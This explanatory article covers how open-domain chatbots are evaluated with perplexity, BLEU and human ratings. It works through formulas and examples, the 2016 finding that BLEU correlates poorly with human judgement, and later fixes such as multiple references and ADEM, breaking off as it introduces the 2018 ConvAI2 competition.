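# Perplexity, BLEU and human ratings in the evaluation of open-domain chatbots

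## How perplexity, BLEU and human ratings are computed

An open-domain chatbot converses on any topic, with no fixed task. Closed-domain chatbots do tasks such as booking flights or resetting passwords, so developers can check whether they succeeded. Open-ended conversation has no comparable outcome to check, so developers have relied on substitutes. Perplexity measures how well the chatbot's underlying model predicts what people wrote. BLEU measures the overlap in short word sequences between the chatbot's reply and a reply from a recorded conversation. Both are computed automatically and cost almost nothing. Having people rate the replies is slow, but most researchers treat these ratings as the standard that the automatic scores should match.

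Conversation is hard to score because a message has no single correct reply. Roller, Boureau and colleagues note in *Open-Domain Conversational Agents* (2020) that the question "What are you doing tonight?" has many good answers with hardly a word in common. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which one speaker suggests going to see a film. In the recorded reply, the other speaker declines and asks for something active. An equally sensible reply, which shares no words with the recorded one, accepts and mentions that a film about Turing is out.

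Translators have far less freedom than people replying to a message, because the source sentence fixes the meaning. In *Data-Driven Response Generation in Social Media*, Ritter, Cherry and Dolan (2011) ran translation software on Twitter conversations. The software, which links words in one text to their counterparts in the other, found an average of 14 links between a French news sentence and its English version, and 1.7 between a Twitter post and its reply.

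### Tokens, probabilities and decoding

Most of these chatbots use a language model, a program that gives every possible next token a probability based on the text so far. A token is a word or a piece of a word. *A Neural Conversational Model* (Vinyals and Le, 2015) describes an early neural chatbot from Google whose tokens were the 100,000 most frequent words in a collection of film subtitles. Most later systems split rare words into pieces, so that a small vocabulary can represent any text. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) presents Meena, a Google chatbot with a vocabulary of 8,000 such pieces.

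To produce a reply, the model reads the conversation and computes a raw score for each token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. *Large Language Models*, a chapter of a university textbook on language processing, gives an example in which the text so far is "So long and thanks for" and the vocabulary has only four words. The scores are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", and the probabilities are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. A procedure called decoding then chooses one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the chosen token marks the end of the reply.

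Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "all". The same conversation therefore always gets the same reply, and the text tends to be generic and repetitive. Greedy decoding can also miss the reply that is most probable as a whole. Suppose the first word has a probability of 0.6 of being "i" and 0.4 of being "mountains", and the most probable second word has a probability of 0.3 after "i" and 0.9 after "mountains". Greedy decoding starts with "i" and produces a pair with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, while the best pair starting with "mountains" has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several of the most probable partial replies at each step. It works well in translation, where the source text narrowly limits what the output can say.

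Sampling draws the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so that "all" comes up about 44 times in a hundred and "that" about 8 times. This brings variety and also some nonsense. Each odd token is improbable, but a real vocabulary holds so many of them that one turns up every so often. A setting called temperature makes this rarer or more frequent: the decoder divides every raw score by the temperature before applying the softmax. Values below one shift probability toward the likely tokens, and values above one even the probabilities out, as the chapter's own example shows:

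| Next word | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. With *k* = 2 and a temperature of 1, the probability of "all" rises to 0.57 and that of "the" to 0.43, and the other two words cannot occur.

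A user talks to a model together with a decoding procedure, and the same model can be dull under greedy decoding and erratic under plain sampling. Perplexity depends only on the model, but BLEU and human ratings also depend on the decoding procedure.

### Perplexity

To compute perplexity, an evaluator takes a text that people wrote and that the model did not see in training, and goes through it token by token. At each position the model receives everything that came before, and the evaluator notes the probability *p* that it gave to the token that really came next. For a text of N tokens:

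perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) )

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), an earlier chapter of the same textbook, gives the equivalent form (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N), which is the inverse probability of the text, corrected for its length. Without this correction, a text's score would worsen as it got longer, because each additional token multiplies the text's probability by a number below one.

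If a model gives the four tokens of a recorded reply the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.2, their product is 0.0025 and the perplexity is 0.0025^(−1/4) = 4.47. Logarithms give the same result, since the natural logarithms of the probabilities average −1.498 and *e* to the power of 1.498 is 4.47. A model that spread its probability evenly over four or five tokens at every step would score about the same. Lower perplexity is better. The minimum is 1, for a model that gives every token a probability of 1, and there is no maximum. Lowering the third token's probability from 0.1 to 0.001 would raise the perplexity of the whole reply to 14.1, so one improbable token can more than triple the score of a short text.

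Jurafsky and Martin illustrate perplexity with a language that has only three words, red, green and blue. A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on any text in this language. A second model gives red a probability of 0.8 and the other two words 0.1 each. It scores 1.89 on the text "red red red red blue", much better than the first model, but 6.6 on "blue blue blue blue red", which is worse. Perplexity depends on both the model and the text, so a figure quoted without its test text means very little.

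*Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation* (2019) reports the perplexity of a baseline language model on three data sets: 66.29 on technical-support chats about the Ubuntu operating system, 44.37 on the Switchboard telephone conversations and 74.74 on film subtitles. It also lists the average negative log-probabilities, 4.19, 3.79 and 4.31, whose exponentials match the perplexities apart from rounding. The perplexity is probably highest on films because film dialogue is harder to predict, not because the model handles it poorly. Vinyals and Le likewise report a perplexity of 8 for their helpdesk chatbot and 17 for their film chatbot. The useful comparison is within each data set, against an older kind of model that predicts a word from the few words before it, which scored 18 on the helpdesk chats and 28 on the films.

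Perplexity depends on the model's vocabulary as well as the test text. Suppose a model gives a ten-word reply a total probability of 10⁻¹⁰. If each word is one token, the perplexity is 10. If a second model gives the reply the same total probability but splits it into 20 tokens, the exponent changes from −1/10 to −1/20 and the perplexity drops to 3.2, although neither model predicted the reply better. Older chatbots with whole-word vocabularies also replace every rare word with a single "unknown" token, which is easier to predict than the word itself. Jurafsky and Martin therefore allow comparisons only between models with identical vocabularies. Meena's perplexity of 10.2 over its 8,000 word pieces cannot be compared with the 17 that Vinyals and Le obtained over 100,000 whole words, because both the vocabularies and the test texts differ.

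Perplexity is computed on human-written text rather than the chatbot's own replies, so the evaluator never runs the decoding procedure. Switching a chatbot from greedy decoding to sampling can change every reply it gives without changing its perplexity. The test is also easier than a conversation. When the model predicts the fifth token of a recorded reply, it has the four tokens that the person wrote, whereas in use it must continue from its own output, including any mistakes.

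Some published descriptions don't clearly separate perplexity on recorded text from perplexity on a model's own output. *An Affect-Rich Neural Conversational Model with Biased Attention and Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss* (2018) presents low perplexity as a sign that a model is more confident about the replies it generates, and warns that a model could achieve it by always generating short ones. Both remarks would apply to a score of the model's own output, but not to perplexity on recorded text, where the model generates nothing. Other researchers do compute perplexity on generated text, under the same name. *Comparison of Diverse Decoding Methods from Conditional Language Models* (2019) averages it over the ten best replies that each decoding method produced. When a second model scores the generated text, the result is called generative perplexity, and a low value means only that the second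 model gives the text a high probability.

Frederick Jelinek and colleagues proposed perplexity in 1977 as a measure of how difficult a speech-recognition task is, according to *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* by Rudd, Andrews and Tully (2025). It became the usual score for language models and entered dialogue research around 2015, when researchers began to build chatbots as language models. Computing it took little extra work, because training such a model already means lowering the average negative log-probability of the next token, and perplexity is the exponential of that quantity on new text. Vinyals and Le wrote that their chatbot conversed well "despite optimizing the wrong objective function". They considered it wrong because people talk to exchange information over many turns, not to produce the likeliest next sentence.

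Jurafsky and Martin write that lower perplexity usually goes with better performance on a task but does not guarantee it, and that developers should, where possible, confirm an improvement on the task itself. An open-domain chatbot's task is conversation, so confirming an improvement means asking people to rate its conversations.

### BLEU

BLEU, short for "bilingual evaluation understudy", scores a candidate text by comparing it with one or more reference texts. Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM introduced it in 2002 as a quick substitute for human judges of machine translation. For a chatbot, the candidate is its reply, and the reference is normally the reply a person gave in the recorded conversation.

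The unit of comparison is the n-gram, a run of *n* consecutive words. For each length *n*, the precision pₙ is the number of n-grams in the candidate that also occur in the reference, divided by the number of all n-grams in the candidate. The count of matches has a cap, which Papineni and colleagues called clipping: an n-gram counts at most as often as it occurs in the reference. Against the reference "i love the beach in summer", the candidate "the the the the" would otherwise have a perfect single-word precision of 4/4. With clipping it has 1/4. (Anyone who looks the formula up in Liu and colleagues should know that their printed version divides by the n-grams of the reference. The original divides by those of the candidate.)

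BLEU then combines the precisions for all lengths up to N by their geometric mean and multiplies the result by a brevity penalty, BP:

BLEU-N = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

Precision alone would favour very short texts, so BLEU multiplies it by a brevity penalty. The penalty is 1 if the candidate is at least as long as the reference, and otherwise exp(1 − r/c), where *r* is the length of the reference and *c* is the length of the candidate. For example, the candidate "the beach" has perfect precision for both single words and pairs, but it has two words and the reference has six, so its score with N = 2 is exp(1 − 6/2) ≈ 0.14. N is usually 4, but for short replies many researchers also report BLEU-2, which stops at word pairs.

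Suppose the question is "where do you like to go on holiday ?" and the recorded answer is "i love the beach in summer". A chatbot answers "i hate the beach in summer". Five of its six words occur in the reference, and so do three of its five word pairs: "the beach", "beach in" and "in summer". The lengths are equal, so there is no penalty, and BLEU-2 is the square root of 5/6 × 3/5, or 0.71. This is a very high BLEU score for a reply that contradicts the reference and does not answer the question. Another chatbot gives a good answer, "mountains , usually", but scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference.

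A reply that overlaps with the reference can also score zero. "i love mountains in summer" shares four words and two word pairs with the reference, which gives it a respectable BLEU-2 of 0.52. But it shares no run of three words, and a geometric mean that includes a zero is zero, so its BLEU-4 is 0. Smoothing avoids this by replacing the zero with a small number. One common method adds one to both the matches and the total for every length above single words, which raises this reply's BLEU-4 to about 0.37. Other methods give other values, so two papers can report different BLEU-4 scores for the same replies. Smoothing of this kind does not help "mountains , usually", which shares no words with the reference.

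Much of this comes from using BLEU for a job its inventors did not have in mind. They designed it to score a whole translated test set. The evaluator adds up the matches over all the sentences and divides by the combined total, so a sentence without a four-word match does little harm to the score. They also intended it to be used with several reference translations by different people, so that a match with any of them counts. If the holiday question had a second recorded answer, "mountains , every time", then "mountains , usually" would score 0.41 instead of 0. Conversation data rarely contains a second answer, because each turn happened once. Liu and colleagues describe a workaround from a 2015 study by Sordoni and colleagues, who searched the rest of their data for 15 further replies to serve as references. Rudd and colleagues, writing for developers of present-day systems, still advise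 using several differently worded reference answers per response for word-overlap scores.

Chatbot researchers adopted BLEU along with the methods of machine translation. Ritter and colleagues treated a reply as a translation of the message before it, and trained standard translation software on about 1.3 million Twitter conversations. The unmodified software copied from its input. It answered a post about a soup that smelled gorgeous with "i'm slowly making this soup ...... and you smell gorgeous!" After discouraging such copying, they used human judgements to compare the system with others, and tried BLEU as a secondary measure. They were wary of BLEU and chose not to tune their system automatically, because they considered the automatic evaluation of replies an unsolved problem.

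Later papers used BLEU less cautiously. *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model* (2016) used it both to tune its chatbots and to evaluate them, citing earlier work as evidence that BLEU correlates well with human judgement, and reported perplexity as a second indicator. Its results show how low BLEU scores in dialogue can be. With one reference per message, a standard model scored 0.92% and a model with information about the speaker scored 1.12%, or 0.0092 and 0.0112 on the scale from 0 to 1, which the paper presents as a gain of 21.7%. The reply about hating the beach would score 71% on the same scale. Later in 2016, the test by Liu and colleagues found that BLEU correlated poorly with human judgement, and by 2018 *An Affect-Rich Neural Conversational Model* called perplexity the only well-established automatic method for evaluating conversation.

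### Human ratings

Human ratings can be collected in many ways, which limits how much they can settle. Raters may score each chatbot on a scale, or they may make a pairwise comparison, choosing the better of two chatbots shown side by side. They may judge a single reply or an entire conversation, and they may have read the conversation or taken part in it themselves.

In *An Affect-Rich Neural Conversational Model*, five raters scored each reply to 100 test sentences from 0 to 2. A grammatical, relevant and natural reply earned 2, a correct reply that would fit almost anywhere earned 1, and an ungrammatical or irrelevant one earned 0. *Comparison of Diverse Decoding Methods* instead used separate yes-or-no ratings for whether a reply was fluent, adequate and interesting. It collected three judgements on each of ten replies to each of 100 prompts, or 3,000 judgements per decoding method.

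Ritter and colleagues compared systems in pairs. For each pair, they took 200 Twitter posts and showed each post with two replies, in random order, to three workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers chose the better reply and earned one cent per judgement, so a full comparison cost six dollars in wages. The translation system was also compared with the replies that people had actually written, and it beat them in 15% of cases. Vinyals and Le had four judges choose between their chatbot and CleverBot, an established chatbot, on 200 questions.

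Rating one reply at a time takes little work but misses faults that only show over several turns, such as repetition and contradiction. When Vinyals and Le asked their chatbot what its job was, it said it was a lawyer, but when they then asked what it did, it said it was a doctor. A rater who saw only one of these answers would have no reason to object. In a second approach, raters therefore talk with a chatbot for several minutes and then rate the whole conversation, typically from 1 to 5. Roller and colleagues note that this takes more work, that people are unreliable at rating on an absolute scale, and that the first chatbot a rater meets can affect the ratings of later ones.

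Some evaluations mix these designs. Adiwardana and colleagues had people chat freely with a chatbot and label each reply as they went for whether it made sense and whether it was specific to the context. These labels give a combined score, the Sensibleness and Specificity Average (SSA). Facebook researchers developed ACUTE-Eval, in which a rater reads two complete conversations and picks the better chatbot. The conversations can come from people who talked to the chatbots earlier or from self-chat, in which one chatbot plays both sides. Roller and colleagues found that self-chat gave results close to those from human conversations for most systems, but not all.

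Adiwardana and colleagues also distinguish between static and interactive evaluation. In static evaluation, raters judge replies to a fixed set of conversation openings, while in interactive evaluation they judge replies from free conversations between people and the chatbot. A fixed set can be reused and gives every chatbot the same test, but whoever compiled it chose the topics. Free conversation removes that bias, but each chatbot then faces different questions.

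What a human rating measures depends on the wording of the question. Raters may be asked how much they would want to keep talking to a chatbot, which measures its engagingness, or how much it sounds like a person, which measures its humanness. A chatbot can do well on one and badly on the other, so a finding that an automatic metric "agrees with human judgement" strictly applies only to the question those raters answered.

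### Correlation and agreement

To test whether an automatic metric can replace human ratings, researchers score the same items both ways and measure how strongly the scores correlate. Pearson's correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the points fit a straight line. Spearman's correlation uses ranks instead of values, so it depends only on the order of the items. R², the coefficient of determination, is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit on the other accounts for. With two quantities, it equals the square of Pearson's correlation.

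Suppose four chatbots have perplexities of 10, 12, 15 and 40 and average ratings of 4, 3, 2 and 1. Ratings fall each time perplexity rises, so Spearman's correlation is −1. The negative sign is desirable because lower perplexity is better. The last chatbot lies far from the line that the other three roughly follow, so Pearson's correlation is −0.86 and R² is 0.74. R² has no sign, so a reader has to check the plot or the surrounding text to learn whether perplexity rose or fell as ratings improved.

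The correlation between a metric and human ratings also depends on what each data point represents. An evaluator can compute BLEU for each reply and compare it with that reply's rating. Perplexity normally yields one value for a model on a test set, so each point is an entire chatbot, and a study may have only a handful of points. Liu and colleagues left perplexity out of their test for this reason, and also because some chatbots pick their replies from a stored collection and assign no probabilities to tokens. A metric can correlate very strongly with ratings across chatbots and still be useless for telling a good reply from a bad one, because averaging over hundreds of replies removes most of the noise.

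Human ratings are noisy, and inter-rater agreement estimates how noisy. The raw percentage of matching judgements overstates how reliable the ratings are, because some matches happen by chance. If two people each say "yes" to 80% of replies at random, they will agree 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Two raters who each say "yes" to 80% of replies and agree on 84% of them have a kappa of (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same kind of correction to any number of raters, and can handle missing judgements and scales on which some disagreements are larger than others. For both measures, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. When Adiwardana and colleagues asked five workers per reply whether a Meena model's reply made sense, the workers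 agreed 76% of the time, and alpha was 0.42.

Values like that are common in this field. Ritter and colleagues used a close relative of kappa that assumes an even split between the two options, and most of their comparisons fell between 0.2 and 0.4, which corresponds to raw agreement of 60 to 70%. They argued that this was acceptable because often both replies are good or both are bad, leaving no right choice to agree on, and because a comparison of two systems combines hundreds of judgements. Their argument holds for random disagreement, but not where raters share a bias, such as a preference for longer replies. A high kappa would not rule out such a bias.

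## The 2016 test of BLEU against human judgement

By 2016 several research groups were reporting BLEU scores for their chatbots, usually against a single reference reply, but hardly anyone had checked whether the scores agreed with what people thought of the replies. Liu and colleagues tested this with 25 volunteers from their computer science department. The volunteers read the start of a conversation and one possible reply, and rated the reply from 1 (not sensible in the context) to 5 (very reasonable).

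The conversations came from Twitter and from technical-support chats about Ubuntu. For each data set, the volunteers saw 100 replies, five for each of 20 conversations. One reply was a message taken at random from elsewhere in the data, one was written by a person, and three came from chatbots. Two of the chatbots pick a reply from a stored collection, and the third, HRED, composes its own. This mix gave the raters replies of widely varying quality. It should also have made the test easy for BLEU, since any useful metric ought to score a random message below a human answer.

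Liu and colleagues excluded two volunteers whose kappa with the others was below 0.2. The median kappa among the remaining 23 was about 0.55. When they split the raters at random into two halves, the halves' scores had a Spearman correlation of about 0.95, so the combined ratings were reliable enough to test a metric against. On Twitter, the correlation with human ratings was 0.36 for BLEU-2 and 0.34 for BLEU-4. On Ubuntu, it was 0.04 and 0.12. With 100 replies, a correlation must be at least about 0.2 to differ from zero at the usual 5% level, so only the Twitter correlations are significant.

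Most of the Twitter correlation of 0.36 turned out to be an artefact. Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017), in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, noticed that every message in the data began with a speaker marker left over from preparing the text for HRED. BLEU had counted these markers as words, so a marker followed by the same first word in both replies counted as a matching word pair. Once they removed the markers, none of the BLEU correlations differed significantly from zero. Four of the six researchers behind the 2016 test took part in this correction, which appears in an appendix.

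| Spearman's correlation with ratings | Twitter, as published | Twitter, markers removed | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.17 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-3 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| One half of the raters with the other | 0.95 | – | 0.96 |

The sample was small. For a correlation of 0.36 over 100 independent replies, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.18 to 0.52, and the real uncertainty is larger because the replies came in groups of five to the same conversation. Lowe and colleagues therefore collected ratings of 4,104 replies to 1,026 Twitter conversations from workers on Mechanical Turk. BLEU-2 had a correlation of 0.04 with these ratings and BLEU-4 had one of 0.05, with a margin of error of about 0.03. Noise in the ratings does not explain BLEU's result. Each reply had only one rating, and such noisy ratings lower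 the correlation of any metric, but another metric, described below, reached 0.43 on part of the same data.

### Why BLEU and the raters disagreed

The main cause, as the film invitation illustrates, is that most good replies share few or no words with the recorded one. Lowe and colleagues used a test set of 616 replies, 237 of which human raters scored 4 or 5. They rescaled BLEU-2 and ROUGE, another word-overlap score, to match the human scale, and found that both metrics gave 146 of these 237 replies a 2 or lower.

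In the 2016 test, only four replies had a BLEU-4 score above 10⁻⁹. Smoothing alone kept the other scores above zero, and they still depended on shared words and word pairs. BLEU-4 therefore ranked the replies in much the same order as BLEU-2, which is why the two metrics' Spearman correlations are almost equal. The Pearson correlations in the same uncorrected data differed more, at 0.14 for BLEU-4 and 0.39 for BLEU-2. Liu and colleagues describe BLEU-3 and BLEU-4 as noisy versions of BLEU-2 and advise anyone who must use BLEU on dialogue to count nothing longer than word pairs.

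Length also affected BLEU-2 scores. Replies that differed from the reference by more than about six words averaged 0.042, against 0.074 for those closer in length, but the raters gave the two groups nearly the same average, 2.57 and 2.66. When Liu and colleagues removed very common words and punctuation, the correlation between BLEU-2 and human ratings on Twitter fell from 0.36 to 0.20, so some of the apparent agreement came from words that carry little meaning.

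BLEU also leaves out the message that the chatbot is answering. Lowe and colleagues show this with a variant of the film invitation. In the recorded reply, the person says that the film about Turing looks great, while the chatbot answers that it would rather do something active. Both are good answers to the invitation. If the first speaker had instead asked whether the other had heard of any good films lately, the recorded reply would still fit, but the chatbot's would be irrelevant. Its BLEU score would be the same, because the score is calculated from only the two replies.

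Liu and colleagues also tested three metrics that compare meanings instead of words, and these did no better. The metrics use word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar ways. Their correlations with human judgement were 0.21 to 0.23 on Twitter, before the correction for speaker markers, and indistinguishable from zero on Ubuntu. In one Twitter conversation, somebody says they have never felt sadder, and the proposed reply is "i'm just so happy for you". The embedding metrics scored this reply highly, probably because "happy" has a similar embedding to "welcome", a word in the reference.

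The same metrics had shown clear differences between the chatbots. On Ubuntu, HRED averaged 0.58 on one metric and a simpler language model averaged 0.13, with margins of error of 0.003. A researcher with only these figures would have reported a large, statistically significant improvement, even though the metric had no detectable relation to the human ratings.

### Single replies and whole chatbots

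Gao, Galley and Li (2018), in *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI*, object that Liu and colleagues tested BLEU on single replies, although its inventors designed it for whole test sets. Even in translation, metrics usually correlate poorly with human judgement on single sentences, while the best metrics reach correlations above 0.95 when ranking entire systems. The objection is partly fair, since most developers want to use BLEU to rank chatbots, not single replies.

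Later evidence suggests that BLEU also cannot rank chatbots as human raters do, at least with one reference reply. *Evaluating Dialogue Generation Systems via Response Selection* (2020) ranked chatbots by their BLEU scores on 7,393 samples from DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations. This ranking had no correlation with the human one, although the rankings from two halves of the raters had a correlation of 0.87. Lowe and colleagues also compared average BLEU scores with average human ratings for three chatbots and a set of human replies. The Pearson correlation was 0.31 for BLEU-2 and −0.54 for BLEU-4, but four points are far too few to support either figure.

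In *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References*, Gupta, Mehri and colleagues (2019) scored four chatbots and a set of human-written replies on all 6,740 contexts in the DailyDialog test set. Compared with the single recorded reply to each context, the human-written replies had a BLEU-2 of 0.051, and three of the four chatbots scored higher, from 0.052 to 0.066. These chatbots tended to give dull, generic replies, and averaging over thousands of contexts did not remove the advantage that common phrases gave them.

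When Gupta and colleagues scored the same replies against several references, the people came out well ahead, at 0.164 against 0.106 for the best chatbot. (The comparison is not entirely clean, since the workers wrote their replies in sets of four, and one from each set served as the human entry.)

### More reference replies

The oldest attempt to repair BLEU for dialogue, *ΔBLEU* (Galley, Brockett and colleagues, 2015), predates the 2016 test. It builds on the workaround of taking extra references from other conversations. For each of 2,114 Twitter exchanges, the researchers searched 29 million others for up to 15 replies to similar messages. Many of these replies did not fit their new context, so five raters scored each one, and the researchers converted the scores into weights from −1 to 1. The metric, also written deltaBLEU, gives each matching n-gram the weight of the best-rated reference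 that contains it, so a match found only in badly rated references counts against the reply.

Suppose the question about holidays has two references: "i love the beach in summer", with a weight of 0.9, and "i love that song", which came from another conversation and has a weight of −0.6. A chatbot answers "i love that song". Ordinary BLEU weights the references equally, so the answer's single-word precision is 4/4. Under ΔBLEU, "i" and "love" get 0.9 each because they also occur in the first reference, while "that" and "song" get −0.6 each. The sum is 0.6 and the maximum for four words is 4 × 0.9 = 3.6, so the precision is 0.6/3.6, or about 0.17. If every reference had a weight of 1, the formula would reduce to ordinary BLEU.

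Galley and colleagues compared BLEU and ΔBLEU with human ratings on groups of 100 replies. Ordinary BLEU had a Spearman correlation of 0.26 with one reference, 0.34 with only the well-rated references, and 0.32 with all of them, because the poorly rated ones lowered it. ΔBLEU with all the references reached 0.48. This is a real gain, but five of the seven systems tested were versions of one translation-based chatbot, so the test does not show how ΔBLEU would rank chatbots of different kinds. *On the Use of Linguistic Features for the Evaluation of Generative Dialogue* (2021) reports that the correlation for single replies was below 0.1 and points out that every new test context needs its own set of human-scored replies. Liu and colleagues had already raised this difficulty and considered such annotation often infeasible.

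Gupta and colleagues paid Mechanical Turk workers to write new references instead of searching for them. The workers wrote four more replies to each of the 6,740 DailyDialog contexts. In a sample, other workers rated 92% of the new replies appropriate or very appropriate, compared with 95% of the original replies. Gupta and colleagues then scored a chatbot's reply against the closest of the five references. In one example, someone in a restaurant asks for the bill, and the recorded reply is "ok, how was everything?" A chatbot's promise to fetch the bill right away gets a BLEU-2 of 0.03 against that reply, although human raters gave it a 5. One of the new references is "i'll get it right away", which raises the score to 0.33.

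Across 500 rated replies, using the five references raised the Spearman correlation with the human ratings from 0.03 to 0.21 for BLEU-2 and from 0.03 to 0.22 for BLEU-4. All eleven metrics in the study improved. The gain levelled off somewhere between four and eight references, so collecting 20 would probably not help much. A correlation of 0.21 is still weak, with BLEU-2 accounting for about 4% of the variation in the ranks of the ratings.

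BLEU has done much better on a different kind of conversation. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) took 889 requests from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. They had other language models write reference answers. With five references, the answer with the higher BLEU score was the one the user preferred 74.2% of the time. Guessing would match the user's choice 50% of the time, and always picking the longer answer 65.1%. Two reward models, neural networks trained on large numbers of human preferences, matched it about 77% of the time. The quality of the references mattered more than their number. With a single reference from a strong model, BLEU matched the user's choice 72% of the time. With one from a very small model, the figure was 60.9%, lower than for always picking the longer answer.

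These were mostly requests for information, code or a piece of writing. One user wanted the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English, and any good answer will contain 6.1 billion and text in both languages. The answers are also long enough to share many words. Good replies in small talk are short and need not share any content, so the result is little guide to the chatbots that Liu and colleagues tested. But it fits their explanation that BLEU works where good answers resemble each other.

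### Metrics trained on ratings

Lowe and colleagues used their 4,104 rated replies to train a metric, the automatic dialogue evaluation model or ADEM. A neural network turns the context, the reference reply and the chatbot's reply into three lists of numbers, the vectors **c**, **r** and **r̂**. The score is

score = (**c**ᵀM**r̂** + **r**ᵀN**r̂** − α) / β

where M and N are tables of numbers that training adjusts, and α and β are constants that bring the result into the range from 1 to 5. The first product is large when the reply suits the context, and the second when it resembles the reference. Training adjusts M and N to reduce the squared difference between the score and the human rating.

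On 616 replies held out from training, ADEM had a Spearman correlation of 0.43 with the ratings, against 0.05 for BLEU-2. A version that compared the reply only with the context reached 0.37, and one that used only the reference reached 0.35. Much of what the raters responded to was therefore in the context, which BLEU does not use.

A developer needs a metric that works on chatbots it was not trained on, and ADEM was weaker at this. Lowe and colleagues left out one source of replies at a time, trained ADEM on the others, and tested it on the one left out. The correlations ranged from 0.03 to 0.22 and averaged 0.15. Part of the drop is expected, because replies from a single source vary less in quality and are therefore harder for any metric to rank. Even so, their conclusion that ADEM generalises to all but one of the sources is generous.

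Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Re-evaluating ADEM*, ran ADEM on Twitter conversations whose real replies had average human ratings of 4 or higher. ADEM gave these replies an average score of 2.75. Reversing the word order in every reply left the average at 2.75. Using the context itself as the reply raised it to 3.03, and answering everything with "fantastic! how are you?" raised it to 3.18.

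Most scores lay within about a third of a point of 2.75. Lowe and colleagues had noticed this narrow range and attributed it to the squared error, which heavily penalizes extreme scores that are wrong. Sai and colleagues attribute it to the multiplications in the formula, which in their analysis push the vectors of different replies close together. The narrow range alone would matter little, since correlation does not depend on the scale of the scores. The stock phrase is more serious, because tuning a chatbot to raise its ADEM score could produce one that asks everybody how they are. According to *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success* (2021), trained metrics had still not come into wide use.

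### Task-oriented dialogue

Liu and colleagues expected BLEU to do better in programs with a fixed task, though they had not tested this. A restaurant-booking program typically first decides what to say, in a formal notation, then puts it into words. If the notation specifies Chinese food, the program can say little other than "I am looking for a Chinese restaurant", so its job is closer to translation than to conversation.

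Sharma, El Asri and colleagues (2017), in *Relevance of Unsupervised Metrics in Task-Oriented Dialogue for Evaluating Natural Language Generation*, ran the test on 100 sentences from each of two sets of restaurant dialogues. They dropped 7 of the 18 raters for poor agreement. METEOR, an overlap metric that also accepts synonyms and paraphrases, had Spearman correlations with human ratings of 0.30 and 0.35, compared with 0.19 on Twitter and 0.06 on Ubuntu in the 2016 test. ROUGE did about as well as METEOR.

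BLEU's correlations with human ratings were inconsistent. On one of the two sets, BLEU-2 had a Pearson correlation of 0.53 and a Spearman correlation of −0.32. On the other, the figures were 0.17 and 0.09. Sharma and colleagues attribute the negative value to the first set having only one reference per instruction. The ratings probably contributed too, because most sentences got the top mark. A few bad sentences that BLEU also scored low could produce a high Pearson correlation, while the Spearman correlation depended largely on how BLEU ordered sentences that the raters considered equally good. Sharma and colleagues recommend METEOR over BLEU for this kind of text.

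*Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (Novikova, Dušek and colleagues, 2017) reports less encouraging results. It compared 21 metrics with human ratings of 2,460 sentences about restaurants and hotels, and none reached even a moderate correlation on single sentences. The highest correlation for a word-based metric was 0.30, for BLEU-1 on one system and one data set. Correlations rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 among sentences that raters considered uninformative, but sentences with low ratings made up no more than 7% of the total. A narrow task makes word-overlap metrics modestly more useful, mostly for detecting the occasional bad sentence.

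### Evaluation practice after 2016

Researchers cited the 2016 result widely but went on reporting BLEU. *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (Finch and Choi, 2020) surveyed 20 papers on open-domain dialogue published since 2018, mainly at leading conferences. Fourteen reported BLEU, nine reported a measure of how varied the replies were, and seven reported perplexity. Lowe and colleagues had already said that BLEU persisted because few alternatives correlated with human judgement either, and because human ratings cost too much to collect for every version of a model.

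The count for perplexity should probably be eight. Finch and Choi list the Meena paper, one of the 20, as having no automatic evaluation, but it reports perplexity and bases much of its argument on it. Liu and colleagues did not test perplexity, so their 2016 result neither supported nor discredited its use in the papers that relied on it.

Most of the 20 papers also included human ratings, but these were hard to compare. Finch and Choi counted 21 names for the qualities that raters judged, such as fluency, relevance and informativeness, and 11 of these names appeared in only one paper. Sixteen papers used static evaluation, and only two, including the Meena paper, used interactive evaluation.

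## The 2018 ConvAI2 competition, where the best automatic scores did not win

ConvAI2, the second Conversational Intelligence Challenge, applied automatic metrics and human ratings to the same chatbots. It ran in 2018 as part of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 23 teams entered. The organisers, Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues, wanted a standard test that would make chatbots directly comparable (*The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)*, 2019).

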